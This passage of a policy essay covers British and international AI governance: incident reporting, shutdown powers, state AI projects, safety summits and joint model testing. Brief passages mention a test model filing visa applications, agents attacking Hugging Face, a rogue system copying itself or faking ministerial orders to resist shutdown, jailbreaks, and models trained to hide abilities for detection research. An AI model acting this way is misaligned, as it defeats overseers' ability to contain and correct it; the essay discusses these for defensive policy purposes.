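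These duties are weak because they fall mainly on the victims, such as hospitals, power companies and data centres. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March that the Bill would make providers of essential services report more kinds of harmful incident. A victim's duty to report would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the victim knew nothing until OpenAI's email. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar criticism of the government's further plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said ministers were only considering a duty to report AI incidents, and that it might apply to victims but not to AI companies.

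A week later, the government tabled an amendment that may fill this gap. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with further rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a much wider power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refuse. She objects that Parliament had little time to examine it, and worries that regulation would delay British access to the models that defenders need. By one estimate she cites, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The risk of delay is a fair objection to compulsory testing before release, but a much weaker one to accident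 reports, which need not delay a release.

The US demand that AI developers report and fix incidents does not appear to bind them. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group called reporting and fixing incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but the article mentions no penalty or way of checking compliance. On 17 October the group was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

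Companies may comply anyway, since the US government has other ways to hurt them, including the export controls it used against Anthropic. Anthropic did tell the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. That warning was also slow, though the applications did no apparent harm.

Australia's plan seems the best of the three. Developers would have to report incidents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The victim could then repair its system while the agency looked for others with the same fault. The News International's *Australia promises changes to criminal law with AI addition* reports that the prime minister,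 Anthony Albanese, also wants a regulator that can evaluate models independently. But the government now expects to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027, so developers don't have to report incidents this way yet.

### Can a government switch a dangerous system off?

In Britain, an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. When a Liberal Democrat peer proposed a similar power, the government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

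British ministers are right that they could not switch off a dangerous model running in Virginia. They could block its connections to Britain, disconnect likely targets and telephone Washington. If the system has copied itself, or anybody can download its weights, closing one data centre leaves the other copies running. Britain also depends on foreign technology, and Mark Boost complained in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that this gives foreigners a kill switch over British services. Boost runs a British cloud company, so he has an interest in saying so.

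A limited switch is still better than none, because a dangerous system might run in Britain. The Bill already contains some of the necessary powers. Regulators could tell companies to isolate high-risk systems, according to City AM's *Labour tightens cyber rules after JLR and M&S breaches*, and Felix notes that the minister could issue binding directions for national security. Sobel's proposal adds equipment and practice, which matter because a legal power is little help if nobody knows how to disconnect the system.

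A minister needs experts who can judge within hours whether a threat is real, because a mistaken shutdown could do serious harm. An attack on a single company that does laboratory tests for the health service led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Closing the wrong data centre might do as much damage. The experts may also need access to the model. In September the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure, and it reversed the policy for Britain only in October, NDTV Profit reported. A similar order during an emergency would leave British investigators without the most important evidence.

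No government is known to have tested an emergency plan against an advanced AI system that was trying to defeat the plan. Such a system might copy itself, delete records that investigators need or send false orders in a minister's name. People already struggle to recognise real warnings. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46 per cent of British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine, although the survey's publisher sells email services. Officials would need a way to confirm orders without relying on the networks under attack.

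A government could rehearse parts of its response now. AISI's Zero Energy exercise had no human defenders, so the obvious next version would add NCSC staff who could disconnect machines, and would instruct the AI agent to evade them. This would test whether people can contain today's agents in a simulation, but it could not prove that they would contain a more capable system whose methods nobody had foreseen.

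### Keeping public services running

The Department for Work and Pensions had to respond to a real attack. It makes about 2.5 million payments worth £1.3 billion every working day, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři s pomocí AI ochromili britské úřady. Vláda neví, kdy obnoví služby*. On 26 November its security team noticed suspicious activity, and the department took some services offline. Existing pensions and benefits still arrived on time, but people could not make new claims online, and the department moved 1,400 staff to the telephones. On 1 December the government did not know when the online services would return.

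Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this was not a final forensic finding. The recovery went fairly well, because the most important service survived. But a catastrophe could hit many departments at once, leaving far fewer spare staff to answer telephones.

Narayan had already warned of an AI breach of UK cyber defences in a speech on 12 October, citing the Australian case, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He announced a task force to protect government systems from rogue AI, and said his department, the NCSC and AISI would work together on containing incidents that involve autonomous agents. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, according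 to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan also said a monitoring service had helped cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If officials find ten new weaknesses a day, that reduces the number open at any moment from about 500 to about 80. Eight days is a big improvement, but the NCSC recommended in December that weaknesses be fixed within hours.

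The autumn Budget added money for these defences. techUK lists £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities, £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield and £165 million for biosecurity, which includes the new AI Biosecurity Lab. AI companies would help to develop the shield, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The three sums total £295 million, more than four times AISI's annual running costs, though they may cover several years.

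This spending could be worthwhile even if the existential risk from AI is small. The government estimates that cyberattacks cost Britain about £14.7 billion a year, so the £130 million for cyber-defence would pay for itself by preventing 0.9 per cent of one year's losses. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the biosecurity money would have to save 83 lives to break even. Better detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines are useful whether a pathogen comes from a terrorist using AI or from an animal. In cyber-security, ITPro reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Fixing those weaknesses would therefore help against human attackers too.

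These benefits do not show that resilience can deal with existential risk. A vaccine is no help against a small group that has used AI to seize power, and a well-defended power grid might only delay an AI system that people cannot control. The delay could be valuable if somebody knew how to use it, for example by finding and shutting down every copy of the system. For the most extreme dangers, preventing the loss of control matters more than recovering from it. However, the Budget's £295 million for biosecurity and cyber-defence is about eleven times the size of AISI's alignment fund.

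## Should governments build advanced AI themselves?

By the time a government tests a model or responds to an accident, a company has already decided to build the model. Some people therefore want governments to build advanced AI, or at least to pay for it. They often compare their plans to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage points out that each name could refer to several plans. These plans would cost very different amounts, and some have little to do with existential risk.

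### Four kinds of proposal

In a national project, the government would take over development of its country's most advanced models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, started the recent debate in 2024 with "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Supporters expect such a project to protect models from theft and to replace several competing companies with one authority that could slow down. The main objection is that it would give a few people enormous power and push other countries into a race.

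An international laboratory would pool money and researchers from several countries. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the European think tank CFG, proposes a laboratory that would study how AI systems work internally and how to make them reliable. If it found better ways to control AI, developers everywhere could use them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that a new laboratory would do little for safety while companies kept racing ahead of it.

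A public model or computing service would offer researchers and firms an alternative to the big technology companies. The EU has 19 "AI factories" that give researchers and firms time on supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. In June 2026 it also chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. Public computers could reduce existential risk if independent safety researchers used them. However, most users will probably want better products, and a public model would not slow the development of other models.

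European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has described the EU's planned "gigafactories", much larger computing centres, as "akin to a CERN for AI" (Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025)). That annoyed scientists who wanted an actual laboratory. Irgens and Hoos, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, accused the Commission of taking over such terms and diluting their meaning.

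The last proposal is public funding of domestic firms. Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and in November 2026 the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*. The main aims are growth and independence. In The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026), the French foreign minister warned that foreigners who control the best models could cut off Europe's access to them, as the US had briefly done with Anthropic's. Funding domestic firms helps address existential risk indirectly, because a government has more authority over a developer on its own soil. But a government that owns shares in a developer loses money when a safety rule delays the product.

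### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner was mainly predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, because superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become civil servants, and the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's.

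He was not confident that the government would run the project well. The Manhattan Project itself started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 an American committee spent months ignoring a British report that concluded a bomb was inevitable. Winter and Bullock see the forecast as another reason to prepare early, whether or not such a project is a good idea.

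So far, the forecast's technical predictions have been much more accurate than its political ones. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true or were on track. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the US had loosened its export controls instead of tightening them. Some of the forecast's deadlines are still a year or two away.

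### Would one project be safer than several?

Aschenbrenner gave three main reasons for a state project: it would be harder to steal from, it would end the race between American companies, and elected leaders would control it.

The first reason for governments to build advanced AI themselves is security, since a spy who steals a model's weights has the model. Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could stop a determined state from stealing them. He thought protecting them would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as help from the intelligence agencies. Hackers are only part of the problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) lists buildings, hardware suppliers, the power supply and staff as separate things to secure.

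Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more attractive target. If three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having a model stolen, the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. Merging them would make theft less likely if the single project's risk were 20 per cent, but more likely if spies tried so much harder that the risk rose to 30 per cent.

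Forethought expects a merger to protect models better against criminals and small states than against China, which has more resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them after the merger. The US government could instead protect several separate companies, or require them to protect themselves equally well. The danger of theft is therefore a strong argument for government help with security but a weak argument for a single project.

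Ending the race between American companies is a better reason for a government project. A single project could delay a training run by three months without losing customers to an American rival. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for somebody to deploy a dangerous system, as *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues. Forethought thinks the gain may be modest, because regulation could slow all the companies at once. Competition also does some good, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

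Merging American AI companies into a government project would still leave competitors abroad. Pooling the companies' computers might lengthen the US lead over China, giving the US time to pause. But a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own companies, stealing more American technology or blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips. If the merger brought American superintelligence forward by four months and China's response brought Chinese superintelligence forward by six, the US lead would shrink by two months. Stopping for safety reasons would also be politically difficult if Congress had funded the project to beat China.

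*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a US race to superintelligence: the US might lose, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of its AI. Aschenbrenner hoped that America would reach superintelligence first and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall et al. reply that China might attack before the American project was finished, or refuse to give in afterwards. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues that such a race is self-defeating. The more decisive the project's supporters say superintelligence would be, the more reason China has to stop them.

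Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the US has let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips. If they are right, an American Manhattan Project could start the race that its supporters want the US to win.

Governments do not automatically know how to control superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US project that used AI to speed up AI research would have a significant chance of accidentally building a system that could disempower humanity. The project's managers would need incentives that let them slow down or halt, and military pressure would work against those incentives.

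### Who would control a state project?

Aschenbrenner's third reason was that no chief executive should command a weapon powerful enough to overthrow the government. He preferred to rely on courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. His point about chief executives is hard to dispute. But those checks depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, and the project would be building systems that could replace those people.

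A single project would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice abuse. Somebody might secretly train the AI to be loyal to one person, and there would be no experts at rival companies who could expose it. Forethought considers some remedies, such as limiting the project to the basic training and safety testing of models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. However, a government could reverse these remedies more easily than it could abolish competing companies.

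Forethought very tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. This view rests partly on its estimate that the risk of doom from AI with the wrong aims is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people think. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for a better chance to pause. Forethought is more confident that a well-designed version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the other.

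A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 is some evidence for keeping developers separate from the state. Anthropic was worried about surveillance of Americans, but Worth's *The Pentagon vs Anthropic* quotes the defence official who led the negotiations saying his department does no unlawful domestic surveillance. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* warns that officials can exclude a company from federal contracts, and label it a security risk, for keeping civilian safeguards. Whoever was right, the company could object and the public heard about the dispute. Probably neither would have happened if a secret state project had built the model.

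The state may take more control without announcing a project. Leicht argued in *Locked Down* (August 2026) that governments have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that frontier AI now threatens it too. Governments can do so because AI companies depend on huge data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill. American officials were already considering limits on open models, restricting access to the best systems and giving intelligence agencies more say over AI policy. Leicht adds that once a government controls the most capable AI, it can use it to monitor everyone else's AI.

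Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks security officials will get involved anyway, so he wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties. Forethought would dispute the fatalism, because a government can protect its interests through contracts and partnerships without taking over. Leicht's remedy is still sensible if he is wrong, since spreading authority does little harm if nobody tries to seize it. The main drawback is delay, because three bodies that must agree before switching off a dangerous system will take longer than one. Several of them should therefore probably each have the power to stop a system in an emergency, while building or deploying one could require all of them to agree. Each body would also need its own experts, or it would end up approving whatever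 the best-informed agency wanted.

### Sharing the project between countries

Another way to divide control is to involve several governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. It would work like this:

- The US would have 52 per cent of the votes. Eight other founders, including Britain, would share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each.
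- Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone.
- Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block one.
- Half of the computers would be outside the US. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could turn the data centres off, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model.
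- Members would ban the training of frontier models anywhere else without the project's approval.

The plan would reduce existential risk through its last rule. With no competitor close behind, the project could stop for several months at the most dangerous stage. Britain would get a small vote but a real share in a veto. The US would have to give up sole control of its most valuable technology, which the note suggests might become possible if American leaders expected AI to improve explosively and needed their allies' chips. Its author has since become more hesitant, and according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the organisation does not plan to continue most of this work.

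CFG's laboratory is much easier to imagine because nobody else would have to stop building advanced AI. It would start with EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Some of its money would go to outside researchers, and its own teams would do the work that needed secrecy or close cooperation. But CFG wants the laboratory both to make AI trustworthy and to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day, and ministers who had spent tens of billions of euros would probably ask more often about competitiveness than about trustworthiness.

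*A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that this kind of laboratory would end up two or three generations behind the companies. It says a version that merged all the leading developers and paused the race would be useful, but that their executives would never agree to it. The post therefore recommends concentrating on binding international limits, because it sees the main shortage as enforcement, not research. That somewhat undervalues research, given the doubts the AISI directors' letter raises about today's safety techniques. A treaty could order developers to stop, but better techniques would still have to be found before it could require developers to use them.

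A treaty-based laboratory might also arrive too late. Seifert notes in *All sounds good except when you look* that the original CERN took almost four and a half years to go from a speech in December 1949 to full ratification. At that pace, the laboratory CFG proposed in January 2025 would be fully ratified in mid-2029. CFG hopes to avoid this delay by using a legal form that already exists in EU law.

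### What £500 million can buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or almost $2 billion a day, according to a count that Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after their first-quarter results. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend as much as each public plan.

| Plan | Money | Time for the four companies to spend as much |
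|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | 8 hours |
| EU gigafactories, public share | €10 billion | 6 days |
| CFG's laboratory, first three years | €30–35 billion | About 3 weeks |
| Main computing cluster in Aschenbrenner's project | $1 trillion | 17 months |

The comparison exaggerates the gap because much of the companies' spending goes to serving customers, which a research laboratory would not have to do. The National gives a lower figure of $450 billion for investment in AI alone by five American companies, including Oracle. But Britain's fund is still only about one-eighteenth of Anthropic's operating expenses for one year. CFG noted in early 2025 that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips. At that price, the whole British fund would pay for roughly 7,000 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000.

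CFG replies that money is not the only thing that matters, and points to DeepSeek's success on a small budget. Clever methods can help a poorer country catch up with last year's leaders, but keeping up with them every year is much harder. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* cites a report that counted 59 notable models from the US last year, 35 from China and 2 from Europe, including Britain.

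European governments have also been slow to spend what they have. Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, but the Commission did not invite bids to build them until July 2026. On 30 November she said that Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

At these costs, Britain could not build the world's best model alone and keep it the best, so a British version of Aschenbrenner's project could not make the race safer by winning it. The Sovereign AI Fund isn't trying to win the race. The autumn Budget gave it £60 million for physical and industrial AI, and techUK called the Budget's sovereign AI money modest by global standards. Britain could afford an ordinary national chatbot, but that would do almost nothing about existential risk. The best models with published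 weights are already close behind the leading models, so a government model would have to beat models that anyone can download for free.

The supply of Chinese models may not last. According to TRT Haber, von der Leyen noted that in October China proposed export controls on model weights. If these took effect, a government that relied on new Chinese models might have to do without them. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some engineers and computers in the country as insurance.

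Safety research on smaller models is a better use of a middle power's money. Researchers can train a small model to hide its abilities or obey a secret phrase, then test whether their tools detect the fault. At CFG's price, 500 chips for such experiments would cost about £35 million, roughly half of AISI's annual budget. The results may not hold for the largest models, which could be better at hiding such faults, so researchers would still need some access to those models to check.

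### Do testers need to train models?

The strongest safety argument for a public laboratory may be that people cannot examine a technology properly unless they have built it. Some research, such as the experiments on deliberately faulty small models, also requires training models. Several of the best-known officials at the American centre had worked at AI companies.

However, no study appears to have compared testers who have trained large models with testers who have not. The institutes' record suggests that a government can test frontier models well without training them, just as the American crash testers test cars without manufacturing them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes in-house research as a core function of the British and American institutes, but neither builds frontier models. AISI has still found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading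 model it tested.

A public laboratory would still need the companies' cooperation. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, notes that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to the companies' models. A government could spend billions on its own model and learn a great deal about it, but the model that escaped control might be one that someone else was running. An institute can get most of the useful experience by hiring people who have trained large models and giving them enough computers to train small ones.

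## What have Britain's summits and the network of institutes achieved since 2023?

Britain cannot afford to keep up with the companies that build frontier models, so its claim to lead depends on getting other countries and those companies to act together. In November 2023 it held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed, along with an international scientific report and a network of government testing institutes.

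### Four summits, no binding agreement

None of the summits' declarations created a legal duty. They differed in who signed them and how much they focused on catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Attention to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, without China | High, alongside innovation and inclusion |
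| Paris, February 2025 | 60 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union; not Britain or the US | Low |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including Britain, the US and China | Low |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially worried about hacking and biotechnology, and they also mentioned problems of control. They resolved to develop public-sector expertise and testing tools, but each country remained free to choose its own policy. Getting China and the United States to sign the same warning was a diplomatic success. A smaller group of countries, without China, joined the leading companies in a separate statement on testing models, the UK government's *Safety Testing*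 (2023).

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. According to a UK government press release, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without further safeguards. The leaders' own text, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was a more general commitment to cooperate.

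The next two hosts, France and India, had wider interests, and called their meetings the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists seven themes for the New Delhi declaration. One was secure and trusted systems, and others included economic growth, science and wider access to AI. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a move away from "theoretical hazards", five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

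### Why Britain refused to sign in Paris

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In July 2025 a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

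The United States also refused to sign but gave no official reason. Its vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", so the Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US."

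Britain's explanation is less convincing because it signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in that text either. The United States also signed, so the two countries made the same choice both times. That could be a coincidence, and the New Delhi text at least called for secure AI. But Britain lost some credibility as a champion of AI safety by refusing to sign the earlier declaration, and there is no sign that it got a stronger one in return.

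### A report that governments cannot veto

The countries at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the scientific evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned it, Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a secretariat inside AISI supports the work. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contribute, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominate one person to an advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback, but the experts decide what to publish.

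Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This gives them a stake in the conclusions, but it also lets any of them hold out for weaker wording. Governments do not approve the AI report, which avoids this problem but makes the report easier for them to ignore. China has a representative on the AI report's panel. The United States supported the first edition of the report but declined to support the second, and IISD does not list it among the countries represented.

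The 2026 edition concluded that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods of managing those risks were improving but still insufficient. This gives ministers in dozens of countries a common starting point, which they didn't have in 2023. The report endorses no particular policy. It also hasn't settled how likely a loss of control is, and AISI's directors still described their own forecast as highly uncertain in November 2026.

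### What the institutes learned from testing together

At the Seoul summit, ten governments and the EU declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came out of that statement and began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have published three joint tests.

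The first, a pilot, showed how easily two laboratories can get different results from the same model. American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test but 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. The testers compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different methods to pick out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, where the three teams had deliberately written different instructions, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 per cent.

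This finding is modest, but it could matter for an international agreement. If a treaty banned models that scored above 90 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap like the one in the mathematics test could determine whether a model was legal.

In early 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with public weights were slightly less safe in most other languages than in English. Protection was weakest against "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models' answers included a warning that the request was harmful but then gave partial instructions.

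The latest joint test, published in July 2025, examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of the fraud and privacy tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Those figures exaggerate the danger, because an agent that refused a harmless request also failed. Two other AI models graded the agents. They disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient. Governments that hope to use AI to read their test records could therefore miss failures.

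The participants wanted to improve their methods more than to rate particular models, so the number of dangers they found isn't a fair measure of the exercises. Still, none of the exercises tested whether people could lose control of a model. The standard runs of the hacking tests also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which AISI has since found is too few to show what the best models can do.

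Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later joint exercise and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The guide advises outside testers on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). It should help the private auditors that American states are about to require, but nobody has to follow it.

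### A network of unequal members

The network's members differ widely in size and work. AISI, with roughly 100 staff and £66 million a year, is much larger than the American centre or the EU's team of 36 evaluators. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, which works out to less than a tenth of AISI's spending per year. France's institute mainly coordinates public bodies that already existed. Singapore's has its own testing software and concentrates on everyday risks in many languages.

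Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computers reserved for its tests. In the three joint exercises they studied, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running one. In the agent test, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

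A network in which two or three members do most of the testing is probably efficient, but it is less useful as a backup. If Britain closed AISI, or the US government stopped AISI from seeing American models, few other members could take over its work.

China is outside the network, although Chinese institutions have had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since February 2025. China signed the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the Bletchley statement on testing. Both sides have good reason to be wary, since detailed work on hacking or biological weapons could help a rival. However, the simpler findings about languages and scoring contain very little that is secret. Sharing those with Chinese testers would be a low-risk way to start, and any agreement that covered Chinese models would eventually need common measurements.

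In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names, Britain's just three days after the Paris summit ended. The industry consortium attached to the American centre later did the same, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. More important than the name, the network's shared agenda is now mainly about measuring AI well. A government can support that without believing that AI is dangerous, which may be why the United States is still a member.

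### Did the companies keep their promises?

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would define the thresholds at which a model's risk became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The list later grew to about 20 companies. The table includes two related promises, one from Bletchley and one that governments made at Seoul.

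| Promise | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Companies, Seoul | Partly kept: METR counted 12 companies with one in March 2025 |
| Do not build or release a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | Companies, Seoul | In doubt since Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 |
| Let governments test models before release | Leading developers, Bletchley | Kept slowly, and still voluntary |
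| Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries, Seoul | Not achieved: each developer still sets its own |

The promise to publish was easiest to check and did the most good, since several laws now make such documents compulsory.

The promise not to build a dangerous model was much more important but has held up less well. Anthropic did hold back Mythos, but its revised policy no longer promises an unconditional pause, which is hard to reconcile with what the company agreed at Seoul. Each company wrote its own thresholds, so it could also keep the promise by setting them high or changing them later.

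Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to early testing had not yet given testers access. AISI has since tested many models before release, so the promise was useful, but developers can still refuse access.

### Starting things and changing what others do

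Britain deserves most of the credit for starting this work. Before the Bletchley summit, there was no regular summit on the dangers of frontier AI and no government institute devoted to testing it. By the end of 2024, ten institutes had formed a network. Several countries adopted Britain's model of a technical body without regulatory powers, and the network uses AISI's testing software, Inspect. The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain, so it may have acted without Britain's influence.

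Institutes modelled on Britain's do not always have as much influence. Australia's, for example, heard about the Medicare breach only after officials had taken the portal offline.

There is much less evidence that Britain has changed what the most powerful governments do. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration, but under its next president it refused to sign the Paris one, did not take part in the joint test of agents and declined to support the second scientific report. China signed three of the four declarations, but it is hard to name anything it did differently as a result.

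Britain probably influenced the companies more. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic had published its own two months earlier, so the British request was not the only cause. But the request helped create an expectation that other companies would publish a policy or explain why they hadn't.

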